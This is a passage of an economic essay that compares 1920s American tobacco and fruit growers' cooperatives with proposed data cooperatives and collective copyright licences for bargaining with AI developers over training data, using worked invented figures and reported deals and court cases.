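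The pool also had trouble finding out how much tobacco its buyers needed. Manufacturers said there was a surplus, and the pool kept part of the 1923, 1924 and 1925 crops in storage. Growers then sold the 1926 crop for about 13 cents a pound. Kehoe says in *Agricultural Relief* that within 60 days of that market's closing, manufacturers bought all the pool's stored tobacco for 21 or 22 cents. He concluded that there had never been a surplus, and that growers would have been at least $20 million better off if Congress had made manufacturers disclose their stocks. A bill to do this had passed the House but failed in the Senate. Stored leaf is not quite the same product as a new crop, so the price gap overstates what growers lost. But Kehoe had a point, because it is hard for sellers to hold out when they don't know how long buyers can wait.

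Kehoe told the committee that the Burley pool, which did not go bankrupt, had good credit and no scandals but could not go on when its five-year contracts ended. "We could not change human nature," he said, and he thought only a law could make every grower do the same thing. A congressman doubted that a law could do this, citing the Eighteenth Amendment, which had banned alcohol.

### Why growers broke their promises

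Free riding explains why a grower would rather be outside a pool, but many members who sold elsewhere did so to get their money sooner. Jones, Jesness and their interviewers spoke to 462 members of four associations between November 1925 and April 1926, and asked what reasons their neighbours gave for not delivering. Of the 337 who answered, 175 said their neighbours needed or wanted their money at once, and only 46 said their neighbours could get more money outside the association.

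A pool paid its members part of the price on delivery and the rest after selling the crop, which could take months and sometimes years. A farmer who sold outside the pool got the whole price on the day of the sale. Many farmers had also mortgaged their crop to buy supplies and so did not fully control where it went. Saitua (2025), in *That sticky feeling*, a history of wool cooperatives in the American West, finds that long contracts and delayed payment gradually pushed out smaller producers, who could not afford to wait. The North Dakota wool cooperative, whose members had vowed to stick together, handled 815,347 pounds in 1920 and 160,671 pounds in 1922.

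The dark tobacco pool shows how the two problems made each other worse. Its president, Mr Morgan, testified in *Agricultural Relief (Pt. 3)* that it began with about 69 percent of growers and reached about 75 percent. Its first two crops were far larger than normal, and the members paid to store the surplus. Neighbours who had not joined immediately received the full price that the pool had supported. Buyers then paid a few growers in various communities unusually high prices to tempt others into breaking their contracts. The Federal Trade Commission, in *The American Tobacco Company and the Imperial Tobacco Company*, also listed false statements by warehousemen and buyers among the pools' possible troubles.

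In principle, the damages of five cents a pound should have been enough to keep members delivering. In the invented example, a member who breaks his promise while the other 99 keep theirs gains about 18.50, or 1.85 on each of his 10 units, so damages of about a quarter of the price would cancel the gain. Dark tobacco growers hoped for about 18 cents a pound in 1925, and five cents is slightly more than a quarter of that. But that year the directors announced that they would not sue members who failed to deliver, because suing so many was too expensive and impractical. Morgan told the committee that the pool then received no tobacco at all, and that the market opened at around 12 cents. Prices might have disappointed growers anyway, but deliveries collapsed directly after the directors gave up on enforcement.

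A pool can enforce its contracts most easily when few members break them. It can take one farmer to court as an example, but suing thousands of its own members is very expensive and destroys any remaining goodwill. Roughly two-thirds of the members who answered Jones and Jesness thought members should report neighbours who broke their contracts, but more than a third thought selling outside the pool was sometimes justified, mostly because of debt.

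Many members were willing to cooperate if others did. Only 125 of 353 said they would sign a new contract, but when Jones and Jesness asked the reluctant ones what would change their minds, 94 of 275 said they would sign if the association secured a major share of the crop. These farmers objected to carrying a surplus for free riders. Sapiro's minimum sign-up suited them because it let each grower commit on the condition that enough others did too. But it worked only at the start and gave no protection if outsiders later planted more or members stopped delivering.

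### Which crops suited collective selling

Hoffman and Libecap (1991), in *Institutional Choice and the Development of U.S. Agricultural Policies in the 1920s*, argue that each crop and its market affected whether private cooperatives succeeded, which in turn influenced the policies the government later adopted. As Saitua summarises their argument, organising and policing a group costs more when its members are numerous, scattered and different from one another. Quarrels over who should bear those costs can break up the group. Where a group cannot detect and punish cheating, government controls tend to replace private agreements.

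In 1929 the United States had about 1.2 million wheat farmers and almost 2 million cotton farmers, while California had 19,098 citrus farmers. Having few growers made success possible but did not guarantee it. Cooperatives controlled 74 percent of citrus output in California in 1925, but only 32 percent in Florida.

Wool and tobacco keep well, so growers could store them and wait for a better offer, which Hoffman and Libecap count as a bargaining advantage. But storage often takes equipment that a single farmer lacks. Knapp and Paramore's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Developments Under the AAA* quotes the sociologist T. J. Woofter's point that anyone who wants to keep tobacco must dry it again soon after curing. Farmers whose debts fell due at harvest had little choice but to sell, while a pool with its own drying and storage facilities could wait on their behalf.

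The drawback of storing crops is that unsold stock builds up. The Burley pool held parts of three harvests at once, and buyers knew it would have to sell them eventually. Hoffman and Libecap (1994), in *Political Bargaining and Cartelization in the New Deal*, therefore count spoilage as an advantage for orange growers, since unsold oranges cannot pile up and depress next year's price. A refusal to sell also hurts both sides more when the crop spoils, because the grower loses the crop and the buyer cannot make up for a missed delivery from old stock.

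### What the law added

Before 1922, American farmers took a legal risk by selling together. The Sherman Act of 1890 banned agreements that restrained trade and did not clearly exempt farm cooperatives. According to Saitua, Illinois courts refused to enforce a milk cooperative's payment contracts in 1895, and federal courts struck down a Texas exemption for farmers soon after the state passed it. In 1911, federal prosecutors indicted a milk producers' cooperative in Boston.

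The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 removed most of this danger. It lets farmers process and sell their crops through a joint association if the association either gives each member one vote or limits dividends on capital to 8 percent a year, and if it handles at least as much of its members' produce as nonmembers'. The secretary of agriculture can act against an association that uses monopoly power to raise prices unduly. States also passed laws to support the contracts. The US Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's law in 1928, in a case that arose when the Burley pool tried to enforce its members' promises, though the pool had stopped operating by then.

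Farmers were allowed to combine, but none had to join, and members still bore the cost of holding crops back. Poor management and opposition from tobacco companies and auction markets weakened a tobacco growers' pool in the Carolinas and Virginia, which went into receivership in June 1926. When prices fell again in 1930, organisers in North Carolina and Virginia could not sign up enough of the crop to make a new pool worth starting. In 1933 Congress passed the Agricultural Adjustment Act, which solved part of the free-rider problem by paying farmers directly to plant less, with money raised through a tax on processors.

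For some fruits and vegetables, the government instead controlled how much growers could sell. Hoffman and Libecap describe how this worked for oranges, whose price fell by 75 percent between 1930 and 1933. The secretary of agriculture could issue a marketing agreement if half the shippers and two-thirds of the growers in a state accepted it, with higher thresholds for California oranges. An industry board then set each shipper's weekly quota, and the government could fine shippers who exceeded their quotas or revoke their licences. These agreements were voluntary at first. After growers and shippers ignored them, Congress in 1935 strengthened the power to issue marketing orders, which bound all growers and interstate shippers of the crop, whether or not they had voted in favour.

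A marketing order removes the advantage of staying out of a pool, which Sapiro's contracts could not do. In the invented example, a vote of 67 growers could make all 100 hold back a quarter of their crop, and each would earn 56.25. The 33 who voted no would lose only the chance to earn more at the others' expense.

California's orange industry accepted weekly shipping quotas in 1933 and kept them, with some changes, until December 1992. Florida's growers and shippers rejected an almost identical agreement. After two more attempts failed, they accepted looser controls in 1939, which regulated fruit size and quality and occasionally halted shipping. Hoffman and Libecap blame disputes over how the quotas would divide the gains, and say that the government kept pressing a California model partly because of its close ties to California's main cooperative. A week's delay also probably cost a Florida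 grower more, because Florida oranges had to be picked quickly, while California's could stay on the tree for two or three months.

Growers who agreed to limits could not stop others from planting. Orange acreage in the two states rose by 21 percent between 1933 and 1940, and output by 79 percent. In the invented example, if 75 growers join and the 25 outsiders respond to the higher price by growing a fifth more, members can earn at most 48 each, less than the 50 they earned before the pool formed. Growers who accept limits on acreage can also undermine them by getting more out of each acre. Farmers planted 8 percent less corn in 1939 than in 1937 but harvested 17 percent more. Any rule that limits supply has to cover the amount buyers receive, as well as whatever is easiest to count, such as acres.

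### Can a cooperative help its members without controlling supply?

A cooperative may not need a large share of the crop if buyers are paying less than they could afford. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a town's only tobacco buyer resells each unit for 9. He pays growers 5 and spends 2 on handling, which leaves him a profit of 2. A cooperative with a tenth of the growers and handling costs of 2.50 could pay them 6.50. If it has room for more growers, the buyer must come close to that price, much as the wheat mill in the earlier example had to match its new rival. Economists call this the competitive yardstick, and it works without anyone withholding crops from the market.

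However, the cooperative can win back only the buyer's excess profit, which may be small where several buyers already compete hard. The cooperative must also run its business nearly as well as the private firm, which the failed tobacco pools did not always manage. Members still have a reason to leave once rivals match its price, as some American farmers did in the 1980s.

The tobacco pools provided a different kind of yardstick. The dark tobacco pool sorted leaf into 405 grades and tried to hold a steady price for each. The market had no published prices of its own, and Jones and Jesness thought the tobacco associations' asking prices had an important influence on what outside growers received. Some of this benefit may have come from better information as much as from scarcity, and information would help even growers who never joined.

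The interviews offer modest evidence that members are more willing to stay in cooperatives that promise less. One of the two cotton associations had used its official publication to explain the limits of price control, and it was the only association where most members said that cooperatives could not fix prices. Nearly half of its members would sign a new contract, compared with little more than a quarter in the two other associations with usable answers. Local conditions may explain some of the difference, because cotton growing was fairly new in that area and many members had joined because they were dissatisfied with the existing way of selling. Better service was worth more to them than to farmers who already had a good market nearby.

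## Could a data cooperative bargain with an AI developer?

Tobacco pools could raise prices only while buyers couldn't get similar leaf elsewhere. A data cooperative faces the same limit, because a developer will pay only for what the cooperative's data adds to everything else the developer could use.

### What sets the price

Suppose a developer would gain G by training a model with the group's data, and A from its best alternative, such as other people's data. The most it would pay is G − A. The least the group would accept is C, its cost of supplying the data, which covers cleaning, legal work and any harm to members. If the two sides split the amount in between evenly:

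price = C + (G − A − C) ÷ 2

In a hypothetical example, 500,000 people pool a large body of text. An AI developer would gain $40 million by using it, or $34 million by using the best substitutes. Supplying the text costs the cooperative $1 million, which leaves a surplus of $5 million. If the two sides split the surplus evenly, the developer pays $3.5 million and each member receives $5 after costs.

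Now suppose 2,000 specialists hold a corpus that is worth the same $40 million and costs the same to supply, but the best substitutes would be worth only $5 million to the developer. The price rises to $18 million, and each specialist receives $8,500 after costs. Each person receives more partly because fewer people share the money, but the price is five times higher only because the developer has no good alternative.

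An even split is an assumption, and a large developer can probably wait longer than a new cooperative. If each group got only a fifth of the amount in between, members of the big pool would receive $2 each and the specialists $3,400. Even if the big pool got all of it, its members would receive $10 each, so having scarce data matters much more than negotiating well.

A developer's best alternative to a licence may be to copy the data without one. If the big pool's text is on the public web, and the developer expects copying it to cost $2 million in legal trouble, that alternative is worth $38 million. The price of a licence then falls to $1.5 million, or $1 a member after costs, because the developer is mostly paying to avoid a lawsuit.

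The cost of supply, C, can also be too high for any deal. It includes only the harm that suppliers could prevent by refusing. Suppose translators expect a model trained on their corpus to take $10 million of their work. If refusing would prevent that whole loss, they would want far more than the $6 million that their corpus adds. But if a model trained on substitutes would take $9 million of their work anyway, refusing saves them only $1 million, and they may do better to sell.

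### Why data is harder to withhold than tobacco

Growers who held back a quarter of their crop raised the price of the rest, because buyers needed a certain quantity of leaf. A developer needs only one copy of each text, and often has it already. Each extra text adds less than the one before. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports that a model's performance typically grows in proportion to the amount of data raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.5. By that rule, losing 1 percent of the data lowers performance by 0.3 to 0.5 percent, and losing half lowers it by 19 to 29 percent. The rule treats all data as alike, so it is a poor guide to the value of a rare collection.

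Copying also helps sellers. Once the big pool has covered its costs with the first sale, it could license the corpus to a second developer for $3 million and raise each member's receipts from $5 to $11. But the second buyer may pay less if its rival already has the same data, and a buyer who wants exclusive use will pay extra only while no member leaks the data.

Rival data sellers can also undercut one another without limit, because each can supply every buyer in the market, whereas a farmer who cuts his price can sell only what he grew. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable prices may not exist in such a market. In the paper's example, many small buyers would accept either of two datasets, and one rich buyer wants only the better one. While prices are high, each seller gains by undercutting the other to win the small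 buyers. Once prices are low, the seller of the better dataset earns more by raising its price and taking the rich buyer's whole budget, and the undercutting starts again. However, prices settled in all the paper's simulations of a market for news data, so endless price wars are possible but not the normal result.

Synthetic data, which a model generates, is another substitute. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think it lets developers partly replace data with computing power, but not for unusual cases and new subjects. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, add that good synthetic data is expensive to make and that models can deteriorate when they train on other models' output. They expect developers to still need real records in fields such as robotics and healthcare. Synthetic data is a greater threat to a group whose data resembles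 what a model can already write.

### What happens when people withdraw their data

Website owners have already withdrawn a good deal of text by asking AI companies' automated collectors to stay away. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by training two small language models on the same collection of web pages, one with and one without the pages whose owners had opted out by January 2025. The excluded pages made up 8 percent of the text. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 percent and the model trained without those pages averaged 42.8 percent.

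Fan and colleagues then removed every page from 1,158 news publishers, about another 4 percent of the text, and the average was 42.6. Scores did not drop, even on questions about recent and political events. One reason is that other sites republish the news. After the opt-outs, 0.27 percent of the remaining documents still contained a long passage matching the *New York Times*, down from 0.35 percent.

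The model trained without the opted-out pages was worse at handling facts from tables and lists and at rejecting false claims. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues added specialised pages late in training, and the medical pages made a noticeable difference. The models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most of their scores were low. A stronger model might lose more, or lose something these tests do not cover.

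Other evidence suggests that a boycott would delay a developer more than stop it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) tested how well developers can keep dangerous skills out of a model by leaving out the relevant data. They withheld data on particular skills from models of up to 7 billion parameters. A chess model that had never trained on answering check still ranked the legal replies almost as well as one that had. When they restored the data, models learned the missing skill from a small fraction of what a new model would need, and that fraction shrank as the models improved.

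This is a problem for a group on strike. Marosi and Antal found that the gap in the model widened with progress, so the developer would still want the data. But it would need less and less of it, so fewer members would have to sell to break the strike. The farm pools had to keep most growers loyal, but a data pool might fail even if only a few dozen people sold.

Neither experiment tested an organised strike. The website owners acted separately, and nobody appears to have measured how an organised withdrawal by ordinary contributors affected a major model. A group considering a withdrawal would struggle to predict its effect, because the developer knows far more about what its models lack. The Burley tobacco pool had a similar problem when manufacturers would not disclose their stocks.

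*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a way to estimate what a data source adds by training a small model with and without it and scaling up the difference. This works only if the sources that help the small model most also help the large one most. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a buyer cannot judge data without seeing it and can copy whatever it sees. A cooperative could avoid this problem by running the trial on its own computers, with a test the developer supplies.

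### What developers have paid, and who received the money

Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly reported data deals. Only 16 had a disclosed value, and those totalled $677.3 million. Six deals included revenue sharing with the people who had made the data, and the only one with a published figure paid $2,500. Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

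Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 transactions with more detail on terms. Some of the reported prices are:

| Data | Reported price | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp's articles, to OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years | The publisher |
| Reddit posts, to Google | About $60 million a year | Reddit |
| Wiley's scientific publications | $23 million | The publisher |
| Tempus's patient and genetic records | $200 million for three years | Tempus |
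| Freepik's stock images | 2 to 4 cents an image | Freepik |
| HarperCollins non-fiction books, to Microsoft | $5,000 a title | Author and publisher, half each |
| Independent music | €0.30 to €2 a track | Musicians, in part |
| Unpublished video | $1 to $4 a minute | The people who filmed it |

A photographer with 500 pictures on Freepik would have earned $10 to $20 if the company had passed on all the money it received for them. Someone with ten hours of unpublished footage could get $600 to $2,400. This gap fits the bargaining model, because developers can easily replace the pictures but cannot get the footage without asking the owner. Images and video also differ in other ways, though.

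Oderinwale and Kazlauskas count seven of the 24 transactions as paying the original creators. The proportion is rough, since their list includes a company takeover and a purchase of shares, and marks several other cases as unclear. Both lists also miss private deals, which may have different terms. Even so, in both lists most of the money went to whoever already held a large collection and had the right to license it.

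One exception is the French newspaper *Le Monde*, whose journalists receive 25 percent of its revenue from AI licences. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute this share to the union's leverage. The journalists bargained with their employer, which already had the contract and needed them for other reasons, so they did not have to persuade a developer that their articles were irreplaceable.

Publishers have kept signing deals with AI developers. News Corp agreed to one with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, and the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement (Tobitt 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). In November 2026, Anthropic paid a news publisher for the first time, in a deal with the Associated Press (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). The magazine group Condé Nast signed a multi-year deal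 with Meta the same month (Davies 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). The timing of *Folha*'s deal suggests that AI developers pay some publishers partly to avoid or end lawsuits.

Smaller publishers may not get similar offers. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, says in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that News Corp's deal with OpenAI is the exception. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, says in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that mid-sized publishers are at a disadvantage. Big publishers have lawyers and small ones mostly want readers to find them, but he says those in the middle have neither advantage.

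Kelly also finds that deals are moving away from training. In 2024 the vast majority included it, but by his count it is now the emphasis in 40 to 50 percent. More deals now let a model look up current articles when someone asks a question. A publisher can stop supplying new articles, but it cannot take back an archive that a model has already learned from. A cooperative with a steady flow of new material would have the same advantage.

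### The case for bargaining together

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that journalists, researchers, artists and users should form organisations to negotiate with AI developers for them. Prewitt works at RadicalxChange, which is building an intermediary of this kind. Vincent and colleagues reason that competition pushes a product's price towards the cost of making one more unit, which for information is close to zero. People who produce information have therefore relied on copyright, secrecy, public funding or a monopoly to earn anything from it. They expect AI to weaken copyright, because a model can extract the useful content of a work without reproducing it. Producers would then depend more on secrecy, public funding and monopoly.

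If producers earn less, they may publish less or keep what they know secret, and developers will eventually have worse data. The companies with the most capital would also capture most of the value of what remains public. Vincent and colleagues therefore want trusted representatives to hold information for large groups and release it on negotiated terms, which could cover uses and reporting as well as payment. They argue from incentives and do not test how much a group could win.

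Under the bargaining model, data pools might gain by negotiating together. Suppose, still with invented figures, that two pools of 500,000 people hold similar corpora. The developer gains $40 million with both, $34 million with either one and $10 million with neither. If each pool negotiates alone, the developer loses only $6 million by going without it, so each pool gets $3.5 million and its members receive $5 each after costs of $1 million. If the pools negotiate together, the developer stands to lose $30 million, so the price for both is $16 million and members receive $14 each after costs of $2 million.

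But if a third group sells similar data separately and brings the developer's alternative back up to $34 million, the two pools together get only $4 million, or $2 a member. Vincent and colleagues advise producers to publish in ways that stop developers from training on their work without a licence. Outsiders don't have to follow that advice, and many have good reasons not to. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that public collections of web text and scientific data keep down the price of commercial data. Someone who writes a free encyclopedia article is in effect supplying data at a price of zero, and a law against this would do more harm than low data prices do.

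A pool can instead organise people whose material has no close match elsewhere. It can also sell something that outsiders would struggle to provide, such as checked permissions, regular updates or records linked across sources. Farmers could also use marketing orders, which bound even growers who had voted against them. Vincent and colleagues ask governments only for permission to combine. American farmers won that permission in 1922, but it did not keep the tobacco pools together.

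### What competition law allows

Vincent and colleagues think legal worries may be the most basic obstacle, because authorities could see joint bargaining as price-fixing between competitors. The Capper-Volstead Act protects American farmers from that charge, but it does not cover people who sell data. In the example above, the two pools gain $9 a member because they stop competing with each other. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that collective action could create a "labor cartel" that is unhealthy for markets.

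In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026), the White House suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate payment together without antitrust liability. Without new legislation, such joint negotiation could raise antitrust concerns, the law firm Baker Botts notes in *White House Publishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. But the White House also said that any such law should not address whether developers need a licence, and that it believes training on copyrighted material is legal. Permission to negotiate would help rights holders little if developers can lawfully copy the same public text without paying.

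In June 2026, Representative Deborah Ross and three colleagues introduced a narrower measure, the *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026*. It would let small owners of music rights, such as those who earned under $1 million from licences in the previous year, bargain together with AI developers or jointly refuse to license. According to the bill's findings, a large music platform can ignore an artist who declines its terms, because losing one artist does not make the platform less attractive. The owners would have to negotiate over more than price, without discriminating between similar musicians.

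One condition in the bill allows only musicians and large music platforms to take part in the negotiations. Read literally, it would shut out the AI developers that the bill mentions a few lines earlier, and perhaps a cooperative's own paid negotiator. However that condition is read, the bill would not help translators, patients or people who post online. A bill in the U.S. Congress (2023) would have given publishers a temporary exemption of their own. It passed a Senate committee but never became law.

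Groups can do some things without an exemption. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that more than 40 publishers and other organisations, including the *New York Times*, have joined SPUR, a coalition that seeks common standards for AI licences, which is different from agreeing on a price. A cooperative that collects, cleans and licenses a shared dataset probably also faces less legal risk than sellers who merely agree on what to charge, since no member could offer that dataset alone. The risk grows with the group's share of the market, and so does its bargaining power.

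### Which kinds of data give a group bargaining power?

General web text gives ordinary people almost no bargaining power. Developers already have copies, republished versions are widespread, and withdrawing 8 percent of the data barely affected the models that Fan and colleagues trained. Publishers get paid because they own rights they can sue over and produce new articles every day, but people who write forum posts usually have neither advantage.

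Conversations are more promising, mainly because the people who provide them are also customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million of a developer's 100 million users leave, and that a tenth of them had been paying $20 a month. The developer loses 1 percent of its conversations, which may barely affect training, but it also loses $24 million a year. A users' group would do better to threaten to move to a rival product than to withhold its chats, and it could ask for privacy terms as well as money.

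Professional records, such as case notes or corrected translations, often have few substitutes, and the $200 million Tempus received suggests strong demand for them. The medical pages in Fan and colleagues' test also made a difference, although these were published articles, not patients' files. But hospitals, employers and publishers usually hold professional records and can sell them without involving the people who wrote them or appear in them. A cooperative may have to bargain with these institutions first, as *Le Monde*'s journalists did.

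Made-to-order expert work looks like the best prospect for raising members' income. Mercor, a company that hires specialists to write training material, was bringing in about $450 million a year by 2025, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. Developers typically pay for an expert's time plus the agency's markup. Even a small cooperative could compete with the agency. If, hypothetically, a developer pays $150 an hour and the agency passes on $100, a cooperative with costs of $20 an hour could pay its members $130. Getting the developer to pay more would be much harder, because most of the profession would have to refuse the work.

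Speech data in a small language is scarce, but it may still bring its speakers little money. Suppose a developer would gain $3 million by serving the language well and $500,000 by using the data it can already get, and that recording 5,000 speakers would cost the cooperative $1 million. If the two sides split the net gain equally, the developer pays $1.75 million, which leaves $150 for each speaker after recording costs. Free collections such as Mozilla's Common Voice could lower the price further. The speakers may also want AI models to work in their language, so refusing would hurt them as well as the developer. They may care more about free use of the resulting model, or a say in which uses to allow, than about the $150.

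## What do collective copyright licences show about bargaining with AI developers?

In the nineteenth century, a song could be playing in thousands of cafés on the same evening, and its composer could not find and bill them all. Collecting societies took over that job, and later did the same for radio and photocopying. They are the closest thing to a data cooperative that has worked on a large scale, and several now offer licences to AI developers. They also have an advantage that many data cooperatives would lack, because copyright lets an owner sue anyone who copies a work without permission.

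### One licence for a whole repertoire

Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, argue that these societies are needed because creative works are non-rival, as data is, and because creators cannot in practice stop people from using a work once it is published. Most creators want people to use their work, so a society usually tries to collect a fee rather than withhold the work.

Members transfer to the society the right to license certain uses, such as public performance, or authorise it to act for them. The society then sells a blanket licence, which is a single permission to use everything in its repertoire. A radio station pays one fee and reports what it played. The society deducts its costs and divides the rest by a formula such as:

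member's payment = (fees − costs) × (member's minutes played ÷ all minutes played)

Suppose, with invented figures, that stations pay €1 million, the society keeps €150,000 for costs, and its members' music fills 500,000 minutes of airtime. Each minute earns €1.70, so a four-minute song played 100 times earns €680.

No rival can offer the same repertoire, so the society could charge far too much. Governments therefore let a court or regulator limit its prices. In Britain, a user who thinks the terms are unreasonable can ask the Copyright Tribunal to change them. In the United States, federal judges set the fees of the two largest music societies, ASCAP and BMI, when a society and a user cannot agree.

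### Licences that cover people who never joined

Under extended collective licensing, which the Nordic countries developed, a society that represents many of the rights holders in a field negotiates a licence, and the law extends it to the others. Non-members are entitled to a share of the money and can usually opt out. However, *Extended collective licensing*, from Finland's Ministry of Education and Culture, notes that rights holders there cannot prohibit photocopying or the retransmission of broadcasts.

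Opt-out licensing avoids one weakness of the tobacco pools, which didn't include growers unless they joined. It covers authors by default but, unlike the marketing orders that bound orange growers against their will, lets them leave if they object. However, it doesn't make anyone buy the licence.

In the EU, the licence also has to fit around a copyright exception that lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning analysis by computer, unless the owner has expressly reserved that use. *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* (Foged, 2026) explains how Denmark combined the licence with the exception. Several Danish organisations, including the music society Koda, advised their members to reserve their rights, and many owners did. On 8 December 2025 the Ministry of Culture approved an extended licence from Tekst & Node, a society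 for written works.

A Danish author who does not reserve her rights receives nothing when a company mines her books under the text and data mining exception. If she reserves her rights and stays in the extended licence, she gets a share of the fees. If she reserves her rights and opts out of the licence, she can refuse or negotiate for herself. But the Danish licence covers only internal use in AI tools, such as teaching in primary schools or work inside a company. It is sold to schools and employers, who already buy copying licences, and not to the developers who train general-purpose models.

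Spain's government published a draft decree to cover those developers with collective licences in November 2024, but withdrew it two months later after authors' organisations strongly opposed it, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026). The draft would have given developers ten working days to stop using a work whose owner opted out, but it did not explain how they could remove the work from a finished model. A national licence is also valid in only one country, so a developer would need a separate one for each EU member state that adopted the system.

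### What the societies have sold so far

In April 2025 the British societies for publishers and authors, PLS and ALCS, agreed that the Copyright Licensing Agency should develop a collective licence for generative AI. ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025) describes it as an opportunity for rights holders who can't negotiate directly. Serena Dederding of the agency told UK Parliament that direct deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers. The licence applies to text used to train or fine-tune a model, or to let a model look up sources while answering. The agency will also cover a buyer against infringement claims by others, according to its *AI Training Licensing for Businesses*.

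Publishers have to opt in and supply their material to a shared store. When the scheme opened to them in March 2026, the agency had only begun early discussions with AI companies (Tobitt, 2026, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*). No developer is known to have bought the licence, and no price is public. PLS's chief executive, Tom West, expects developers to sign up because websites are blocking their crawlers, lawsuits are multiplying, and niche material is hard to gather from many owners. The last reason is the strongest, because the licence would offer a service that developers could not easily get elsewhere.

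The Swedish music society Stim has found customers for its AI licence. *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Stim granted a licence to Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make AI-generated songs. Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden's STIM has launched the world's first AI license* reports that Stim deliberately began with two start-ups. What they pay is not public.

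Stim also had to replace the radio formula, because there is no playlist of the songs a model draws on. Its licence requires the use of an outside company's software to trace each generated song to the works that influenced it. CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* says this makes revenues auditable in real time. CISAC is the international confederation of societies like Stim, so it has an interest in the licence's success. An audit can confirm that Stim applied the software's results correctly, but not that the software identified the right songs.

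In May 2026 Stim's members voted to create a separate category for AI rights. Since 1 June it has covered every member who has not withdrawn, but a song enters an AI licence only if its creator approves that song, according to Stim (2026). This gives songwriters more control than a normal blanket licence, but makes the licence less useful to the buyer. If members approved one song in ten, for example, a developer would get a tenth of the repertoire and have to check which songs were included.

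The RSL Collective, publishers' own collective in the United States, had about 1,500 member organisations, including the *Guardian*, Reddit and Wikipedia, but had not yet activated its licence when the Reuters Institute described it in 2026. It plans to sell AI companies access to all its members' content at a single price, which Digiday reports will probably be a percentage of revenue with minimum thresholds. A publisher can join one month and leave the next, and can sign its own deals in the meantime, according to WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026). Easy exit helps to recruit publishers, but a developer cannot be sure that the *Guardian* will still be in the repertoire next month, which is the kind of uncertainty Sapiro bound tobacco growers for five years to avoid.

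The intermediary that RadicalxChange is building for news publishers is at an even earlier stage, with no named publisher or developer using it. RadicalxChange sees the most promise in collections that are not public, which fit the bargaining model better than an archive that developers copied years ago.

Denmark's press has already tried something close to a full boycott. Its collective, DPCMO, represents almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster. According to the Reuters Institute, the collective has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the extracts they display, though it still disputes the price with Google. DPCMO also licensed ProRata to build a Danish chatbot. ProRata usually shares half its advertising revenue among the publishers whose material it used.

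OpenAI has not signed an agreement with the Danish publishers. It usually seems to make a deal with one publisher in each country, but no Danish publisher has made a separate deal. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, says that OpenAI and Google's Gemini do not deny having trained on Danish articles but "will not pay for it". DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. Unlike the Burley pool, the Danes have sustained near-total membership, but this was not enough to secure payment, because the developers already had the articles and doubted that they owed anything for them.

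### Going to court for a price

GEMA, the German music society, says it has offered AI companies a licence since September 2024. It also sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright by storing lyrics in the model and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers (Hollich 2026, *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*). The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the decision concerns nine songs, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending on appeal.

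In July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company that generates music. The copying had taken place in the United States, so the judges had to apply the American doctrine of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a journalists' union branch, reports that the judges spent 30 pages on the doctrine and rejected the defence. They also found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by bypassing its download restrictions. Suno must disclose its profits from the songs, but the ruling covers only six songs, is not final and does not settle damages, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de.

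A single songwriter could hardly have afforded either case, so GEMA's members are already getting something for their fees. But the courts may adopt a reading of the law that is more favourable to developers. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) concerns the first generative-AI case to reach the EU's highest court, which a Hungarian publisher brought against Google. Szpunar, an adviser to the court, thinks that training does copy works, but that the exception for text and data mining covers those copies. He thinks that retrieving news articles to answer a user's question, however, can infringe publishers' rights. He also advised the judges not to rule on training at all, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The court usually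 follows such opinions but does not have to.

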